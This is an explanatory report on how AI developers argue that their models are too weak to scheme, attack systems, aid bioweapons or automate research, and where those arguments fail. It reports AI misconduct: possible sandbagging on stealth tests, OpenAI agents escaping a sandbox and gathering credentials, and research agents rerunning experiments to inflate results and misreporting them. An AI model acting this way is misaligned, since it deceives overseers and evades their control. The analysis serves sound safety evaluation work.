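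They then asked whether each result would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
| --- | --- |
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
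| It does not reliably show the kind of awareness that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The ratings for awareness are weak partly because the tests overlap. Nine of the 11 tests depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic awareness had a 50% chance of failing any one kind of test. It would fail all 11 tests about once in 2,000 tries if they were independent, but would fail all of three independent tests once in eight.

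The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests very informative: hiding evidence and getting past a monitor. A model might do badly on the customer-support test because it plans poorly. The other two counted slightly against DeepMind's claim, and the reviewers thought the influence test measured persuasion more than stealth. Deep Think came close to human performance at hiding evidence, one of the two very informative tests, so its results are more worrying than the number of tests it passed suggests.

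The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system that could cause severe harm. If DeepMind meant it mainly as research, it was not trying to meet some of the requirements they faulted it for missing, such as a formal hazard log. But Google later relied on the same tests in its decisions about Gemini 3 Pro, so the stricter standard is reasonable for the argument as the company now uses it.

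### Three counter-cases

The reviewers grouped their main objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. The reviewers did not use them to argue that the model would cause harm.

The first objection is that the tests cannot establish inability. The reviewers criticized the narrow choice of tasks and said that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They also argued that behavioral tests alone can never justify the confidence that such a system needs. Engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to support that figure directly. No AI developer could meet that standard by testing, so this last argument applies to every inability argument about severe harm that relies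 on tests alone.

The reviewers' objection that DeepMind had not proved the model wasn't sandbagging is harder to weigh, because nobody knows how to prove this for any model. DeepMind could still have tried harder to draw out hidden abilities. Google did check Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts for sandbagging, automatically and by hand, and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but such checks can detect sandbagging only if the model leaves signs of it in the transcripts.

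In the second counter-case, the reviewers attacked DeepMind's assumption that human oversight of AI would be at least as good as oversight of employees. DeepMind had given no evidence from practice for this. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can read. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, which is less likely among colleagues who think independently. People who review a machine's work tend to trust it too much, get tired of false alarms and work under time pressure. The models may also write the monitoring software meant to watch them.

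The last objection is that a safety case needs evidence about the developer as well as the model. A test result does not apply to a later version unless someone controls the changes, and it is worthless if a model has tampered with the testing software. Managers might also relax oversight to save money. These problems affect almost any developer and are not specific to claims about scheming, but they matter more here because DeepMind's first premise depends on how well the company supervises its AI.

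### Whether accidents refute the premise

The reviewers looked for historical examples of severe harm caused without exceptional stealth, and relied most on two. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

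The Knight Capital incident does not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, since its losses were less than half of $1 billion. One of DeepMind's supporting claims is that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike incident meets the definition, so that claim is false as written.

But both events were accidents, and DeepMind's argument is about deliberate, covert action. An accident does not show that a saboteur could have produced the same result. Companies make so many changes that a few harmful ones will get through by bad luck, whereas a saboteur would have to find one that does great damage and still passes the checks. Overseers also have more to find when harm is deliberate, because, unlike the CrowdStrike accident, scheming involves a plan, which the model may reveal in its written reasoning.

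The CrowdStrike accident is still evidence against the premise. The company's checks let a disastrous update through, and they would presumably have let the same update through if someone had written it on purpose. That saboteur would have needed to know which mistakes the checks miss, but would have had only a motive to hide. An AI that did not care about being caught afterwards might also need to stay hidden only until the damage was done. The accidents weaken the premise without refuting it, because they show that one privileged change can cause severe harm, but not how often a saboteur of ordinary skill would find such a change.

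The reviewers mention a more relevant case only briefly. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader had hidden enormous unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades. The trader wanted to make money, not to harm the bank, but deliberately deceived its overseers. This case refutes the premise only if the trader lacked "top human-level" stealth, a term DeepMind never defined. If the term covers anyone who gets past ordinary oversight, the premise is true by definition, and a developer could never confirm from a test score that a model lacks such stealth.

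OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened after the review and bears on a different assumption, that companies watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch people. The reviewers had considered it moderately plausible that an agent would escape a badly configured test sandbox, collect credentials and establish itself outside. OpenAI's agents did much of this after setting off an alert that staff saw and misjudged. The agents were trying to solve a test rather than scheming, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. But the incident is direct evidence that an AI can get past a leading company's oversight without being especially stealthy.

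### Doubts that DeepMind raised itself

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and DeepMind had already raised ten of them. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might have another superhuman ability, such as writing code that no reviewer can understand, and so cause harm without much stealth. It might also act before people could respond, or have far more opportunities to do harm than any employee. DeepMind also recognised that a company might supervise AI less strictly than it supervises people, because there is too much work to review or because supervision is expensive. The other doubts were about the tests: the tasks might be too hard or too specific, the human scores were unreliable, and the testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability.

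DeepMind considered these doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They had no direct access to DeepMind's internal reasoning, and DeepMind may have had reasons it did not publish.

Most of the defeaters the reviewers added concern how the model is used. An assistant may not need to work out its situation if its instructions already describe its job, its tools and the company's network. It may not need great stealth either if it can divide a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. A model could also harm people openly if its users approved of what it was doing. DeepMind's tests show what the model could discover and hide by itself, but the surrounding software may provide some of what it lacks.

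Some of the reviewers' other objections do not apply to what DeepMind argued. For example, the reviewers note that one of DeepMind's sources on situational awareness also describes failures that do not require it, such as a model learning the wrong goal from its training. This counts against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. But such a failure is not necessarily scheming, so it does not count against the narrower claim about scheming that DeepMind argued for in the text.

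DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review records no reply to the individual objections. Google's April 2026 framework, published ten days before the review, addresses some of the same concerns. The company now aims to test models with suitable scaffolds and to consider high-risk internal uses. It still does not explain why failing the tests would show that a model cannot scheme.

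### Why hacking is easier to rule out than scheming

Showing that a model cannot scheme is harder than showing that it cannot hack, because the abilities needed for scheming would also help the model mislead its testers. A model that is good at hacking may be bad at hiding it, but a model with excellent stealth and situational awareness can recognise a test of those abilities and fail it convincingly. A low score could therefore come from a model that is too weak to scheme or from one that schemes well.

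In the earlier example of a proxy task, a failed test lowered the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 4%, because a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time. If half of all dangerous models hid their ability and always failed, a failure would lower the chance only to about 20%. If all of them did, the chance would stay at 30%.

DeepMind's defenders can reply that models acquire these abilities gradually. A model that is just beginning to understand its situation should sometimes pass an awareness test, or fail one on purpose so clumsily that testers notice. A developer that tests every new model should therefore see warning signs before any model is good enough to hide them. This is a reasonable argument for frequent testing, but it depends on ability growing slowly between tests and on testers recognising a clumsy deliberate failure.

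The Gemini results show how difficult it can be to tell whether a low stealth score reflects inability or sandbagging. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored much lower on one of the stealth tests. The drop may have an innocent explanation, such as a change in how the model approaches that kind of task, and Google found no sign of sandbagging. A drop in a hacking score would raise the same suspicion, but testers could at least start by asking whether the model was capable of hiding its skill. With a stealth test, they are still trying to find that out.

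Google's transcripts also suggest that a model can fail an awareness test because it understands too much. In an easier version of one test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the task was probably a test of whether it could change its own constraints. In another test, where the model had to notice and repair a faulty tool, it reasoned that a strange tool in such an environment may be intentional and should normally be used as it is. A model that acted on this reasoning would fail despite having thought carefully about what kind of environment it was in. The reviewers also point out that the tests record whether a model acts on its awareness, so they cannot distinguish a model that doesn't notice from one that notices and does nothing.

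Testers could train a copy of the model on successful solutions, which is the method that worked best on hidden abilities. But this would teach the copy to evade oversight, so the developer would have to isolate it during the tests and delete it afterwards. For hacking exercises, testers can use attacks that experts have already carried out as solutions, but very good examples of stealth are harder to collect because the people who were best at it may never have been caught.

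## How a limit found in testing is lost when the system changes

A test of what a model cannot do covers one version of the model, with the tools, scaffold and computing budget that the testers gave it. Later users may have a better version or setup. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the many choices that go into a single score. METR picks a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each main task, within limits on time and text.

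### Gains without training a new model

Developers spend most of their training budget on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that improve a model after this stage. It compares them by estimating how much extra pretraining would have raised the model's score by the same amount. If a model trained with C units of computing does as well with a new tool as a similar model trained with C′ units does without it, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

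| Change | Example | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tools | A small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 at mathematics and factual questions | Over 20 |
| Better scaffold | GPT-3.5, in software that had it try several next steps and review them, beat GPT-4 at a programming test | Over 10 |
| More computing per answer | A small programming model with a million attempts beat a much larger one with a thousand | Over 100 |
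| Fine-tuning | A small model retrained on carefully cleaned scientific papers beat one 67 times its size at hard mathematics | Over 67 |

Most of the techniques had a gain above five. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques needed no training, although they could make each answer 100 times more expensive. Many people can write a scaffold for a leading model, even though very few companies can afford to train one.

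The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from the papers that introduced the techniques, and the developers of a technique may have chosen tests that favored it. A high figure can also mean that extra pretraining does little for a particular test. The gains probably don't multiply when someone combines several techniques.

Some newer results show smaller gains. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested several such techniques on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Asking the model the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not help, although this method had improved mathematics scores in the earlier survey. On hacking exercises, neither training on another model's solutions nor letting the model choose among several possible next steps added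 more than four percentage points. This is probably because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so the first test already includes many of the gains that people used to add later.

Repeated attempts still helped. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level exercises if it had 367 attempts at each, though an attacker on a live system could rarely make that many attempts unnoticed. They also used simple scaffolds, and they cite earlier work in which more elaborate ones did better.

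### Updates by a supplier

Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. The supplier can replace the model, change its instructions or connect a new tool without changing the product's name or appearance, much as Tessa's vendor added generative AI to a scripted chatbot. The company that sells the product may keep citing a test done before the change.

A buyer can ask the supplier for a version that will not change, but should also run a short set of tests on the live product every night. If an assistant fails all 50 hacking exercises for months and then solves three, something has probably changed, even if the supplier has not announced it. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the exercises may not cover a new ability.

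### How long a safety margin lasts

Because of these later gains, Davidson and colleagues treat a measured ability as a lower bound. They recommend a safety buffer, where the developer applies stronger safeguards at a level of ability below the one it considers dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

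A low pass mark provides a margin but does not say when the margin will run out. To work that out, a developer needs a scale of ability and a growth rate. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that the dangerous level is M times the current one. After t months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). It reaches the dangerous level when this factor equals M, which gives:

t = d × log2(M)

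With a doubling time of four months, a fourfold margin lasts two doublings, or eight months. Doubling the margin adds only one more doubling time, so an eightfold margin lasts 12 months.

The best-known growth rate of this kind comes from METR. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that in its original data the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

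| Safety margin | Lasts, if ability doubles every seven months | Lasts, if ability doubles every four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 7 months | 4 months |
| Fourfold | 14 months | 8 months |
| Eightfold | 21 months | 12 months |

Google DeepMind expected its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case to last four months, which would require a twofold margin at the faster of these rates. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues covers a year of later gains. If those gains followed METR's trend, the developer would need an eightfold margin at the faster rate and about a 3.3-fold margin at the slower one.

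The interval between tests has to be shorter than the time the safety margin lasts, because the developer also needs time to run the tests and act on the results. METR says that measuring one model typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's trend compares successive models, so it applies best to a developer that keeps replacing the model in its product or makes the same safety claim about each new release. A model whose weights stay the same can improve only through tools, scaffolds and similar additions, so its margin may last longer. How much longer is unclear, and Davidson and colleagues left the speed of such improvement to future research. These gains also come in jumps. A scaffold that doubled the model's horizon would cut a fourfold margin to twofold on the day someone published it.

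### Errors in the measured margin

The growth rate seems more reliable than the estimate of any one model's ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would change an eight-month margin to about three or 13 months.

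The strongest models are the hardest to measure, because few test tasks are long enough to challenge them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer considered a horizon of 48 hours dangerous, the central estimate would give a fourfold margin. At the lower end, the margin would be ninefold and last almost 13 months, but at the upper end the model would already be past the dangerous level.

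By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but its report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could also try to forecast abilities, for example from the amount of computing used in training. But forecasts can go wrong quickly too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

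The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So a fourfold margin between five minutes and 20 gives very little protection. The assumption is more accurate outside that range, so this problem mostly affects weaker models.

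A larger difficulty is that METR mainly tests software work, and other abilities may grow at different rates. According to Newsroom America, the November update also included tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures for real work and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate.

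So a margin may last much longer for a harm that takes months of messy work and good judgment. Assuming the same about hacking would be risky, because models have improved fastest where a program can check the answer, and an attack on a computer usually either works or doesn't. A developer should measure growth separately for each dangerous ability and use the shortest plausible doubling time.

### Models that anyone can retrain

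Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied the worst that someone might do by retraining it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch.

The researchers then did the retraining themselves, using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own products. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They trained a second version further in biology, with a web browser, and a third on 264 hacking exercises. They compared these versions mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss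 with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Retraining substantially raised many of the model's biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer and partly because it became more capable. But the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

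In hacking, the retraining made no clear difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly improve open models' abilities in biology but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

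The researchers acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, including finding unknown flaws in real software. They did not try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out before training, and most of their tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous work.

The comparison with other open models is fairly cautious, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. If a rival scores as high as the retrained gpt-oss without retraining, it is probably at least as capable. The claim that gpt-oss is below the High threshold is less secure. It relies largely on o3 being below the threshold, and OpenAI had recently begun to treat a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry. The retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on the outside tests, so it may have been only slightly below the threshold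 in biology.

The study also tested only the methods and budget of 2025. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer with secure weights can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous. OpenAI cannot withdraw copies of gpt-oss that other people have downloaded, so the model's margin has to hold against every training method and every fall in computing prices for as long as people keep those copies. A ceiling on how much later additions can improve a fixed model would make this less worrying, but Davidson and colleagues did not know whether one exists.

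OpenAI could reply that newer open models will be more dangerous than gpt-oss by the time someone makes it dangerous. That may well be true, but every developer can say the same about its own release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step. For example, 15 releases that each improved on the best previous model by 5% would together double the capability of the best open model. They therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

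### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A limit would last longer if retraining could not easily remove it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create such a limit by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training text, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch.

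Their filter first flagged every document that contained two or more specialist terms from a list. The strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

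The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless biology questions chosen as proxies for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that scored each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The proxy is imperfect, since always picking the longest answer in the original multiple-choice test would get 46% right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

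They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched allows for further training with about 10% of the original computing, roughly 180 times as much as this attack used. An attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined might well be able to teach a filtered model what the filtering had removed.

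Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the input. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model could answer them well when given the relevant summary. It could still read and use facts it lacked, so a web search or a folder of documents might restore much of what the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. This reply is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, but less so when someone needs help combining information from dozens of papers. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer could even make use of the weakness by supplying the missing documents only to users it trusts.

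### Filtering compared with unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. The two methods worked about equally well when nobody tampered with the models, but they failed under different attacks.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
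| Retraining on biology papers | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Supplying the answer in the input | Fails | Resists |
| Retraining and supplying the answer | Fails | Fails |

The second row matters even when nobody means any harm, because a company that adapts an open model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident. One explanation is that training after the fact often teaches a model to suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little more training can bring it back. A filtered model has much less of that knowledge to recover.

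Using both methods gave the best protection overall, but this still failed when the researchers retrained the model and also supplied the answer. Adding false information about biological threats to the training data did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

Filtering has to be thorough to work. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both had been trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the number of biology documents may still leave most facts repeated many times in the training data.

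A filter gives reviewers evidence they can inspect, which few intrinsic limits do. The developer can show which documents it removed, how many dangerous ones the filter missed, and how much retraining the model withstood. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

The method probably suits biology better than hacking. A model that lacks certain facts about viruses can still be useful to nearly everyone, but the skills needed to attack software are mostly ordinary programming skills, and filtering those out would make the product much worse.

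## Where frontier developers still rely on inability

By late 2026, the leading developers had largely stopped arguing that their models are too weak to help with a serious cyberattack or a known biological weapon. They still argue that the models are too weak to replace human AI researchers. In assessments of sabotage, they now use weakness as one of several arguments for safety.

Developers set out these positions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, it places the model at CB-1, the threshold at which a model could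 meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but below CB-2, at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

| Area | What developers no longer rule out | What they still consider beyond their models |
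| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helping someone with basic training make a known weapon | Replacing the rare experts needed for a new weapon (Anthropic) |
| Cyberattacks | Serious damage if a model has no safeguards | Developing novel offensive capabilities (Anthropic) |
| AI research | Doing a large share of the work under supervision | Replacing researchers (Anthropic), or reaching the thresholds set by OpenAI and Google |
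| Sabotage | Some misaligned actions | Strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic considers unlikely |

### Biology and the change of 2025

Until 2025, developers released new models after concluding that the models gave little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI tested this for GPT-4 in January 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who worked on written tasks about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

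In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore only slightly below the acceptable limit.

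Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, including filters on dangerous biology and tighter security for the weights. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring these safeguards, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not established that the model had reached it. In July, OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

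These decisions put the burden of proof on showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If tests leave a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, a developer that adds safeguards only after demonstrating danger would release the model without them, but one that has to demonstrate weakness would add them. The developers could therefore give up the inability argument once they lost confidence in the evidence for it, even if they had not discovered a dangerous ability.

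Later trials have not settled how much AI helps novices. In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

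By contrast, Scale AI and SecureBio found that novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it on biology problems done on a computer rather than in a laboratory.

People who think the danger is exaggerated take the laboratory trial as evidence that practical skill is the main obstacle and that a chatbot cannot supply it. Those who favor precaution reply that the trial used models from mid-2025, that most individual results leaned in favor of the participants using AI, and that a determined group would practice for longer than eight weeks.

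The laboratory trial is evidence against dramatic claims about what a chatbot could do for a beginner in 2025. It only weakly supports a claim of inability, because so few people in either group finished. A simple calculation from the nine successes gives a 95% interval for the AI group's success rate of about 0.2 to 2.8 times the internet group's rate. To rule out a doubling of the success rate, a developer would need a much larger trial or easier core tasks, and it would probably have a stronger model by the time it had the results.

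Anthropic's remaining inability claim in biology is about experts rather than novices. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Naming specific weaknesses makes the claim easier to test than an overall score would, because evaluators can check whether the next model still has them. But Anthropic also says it is somewhat uncertain about its judgment on Mythos 5.1, and it keeps the expanded biological safeguards on the versions it offers to the public.

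### Cyberattacks and ExploitGym

In cybersecurity, models have directly demonstrated the dangerous skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. It succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden piece of data and a second AI agent confirms that it used the intended flaw.

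The results below are for a two-hour limit, with the developers' safeguards and the software's standard defences switched off.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 898 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% |

The best model failed more than 80% of the tasks, although each one started with a known flaw. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed against most targets. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or about $260 for each working attack. The data analyst in the template by Goemans and colleagues, with a budget of $1,000, could have paid for about 29 tasks and expected nearly four successes. Turning on the standard defences reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero.

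Relying on inability is also difficult because capabilities can rise sharply from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's leading model in February 2026, Opus 4.6, solved 15 tasks, and by May Mythos Preview had solved ten times as many. Low scores can be misleading too. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, but it spent less time on each, an average of 14 minutes compared with 67. A developer would have to find out why it stopped so early before treating its score as evidence of inability.

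By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, models had collectively solved all but 198 of the tasks. That total combines many models and runs, so it isn't comparable with a single two-hour attempt. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym, and that Opus 5.5 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported.

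Developers now base their safety arguments on control, but inability still plays a small part. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. When a user asks about certain topics, the system passes the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This safeguard works only if Opus 4.8 is too weak to do the harm or refuses to. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic kept the arrangement of one model with two levels of access, and said that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone.

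Anthropic still sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. This is much narrower than claiming the model cannot help with attacks, and known methods are enough for most criminals.

### Whether models can do AI research

Developers rely most on inability when they discuss AI research. The fear is that models might speed up the development of their successors so much that nobody has time to test the new models or adapt the safeguards. A model that is less capable than a good researcher could still contribute to this, so it matters whether a developer claims that its model cannot replace researchers or that it cannot greatly accelerate their work.

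The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model had to carry out a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, and had to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

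On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains from methods Epoch considered out of scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would make their methods look better, and their write-ups played this down or omitted it.

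Epoch then tried newer models that had probably read about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it from memory, but still fell short of the original, so coming up with the idea was not the models' only difficulty. But the test covered only one invention, and many human researchers would also fail to match a published method on demand. The test shows that these models couldn't be relied on to make such a discovery, but it is weaker evidence of how they compare with an average researcher.

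*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports another test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

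The developers describe their own work rather differently. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code without significantly speeding up the company's progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

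These accounts are compatible with Epoch's result. A model can lead a quarter of a company's tasks, most of which have clear goals and answers that are quick to check, and still be unable to invent a method like SDPO. But Anthropic's figure suggests that a model that fails such a test can still speed up research.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to three times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its measures for Opus 5.5 did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Both can be true, because if progress has doubled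 and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress 1.6 times as fast. The margin below twofold would then be quite small, and METR's range is wide enough that there may be no margin.

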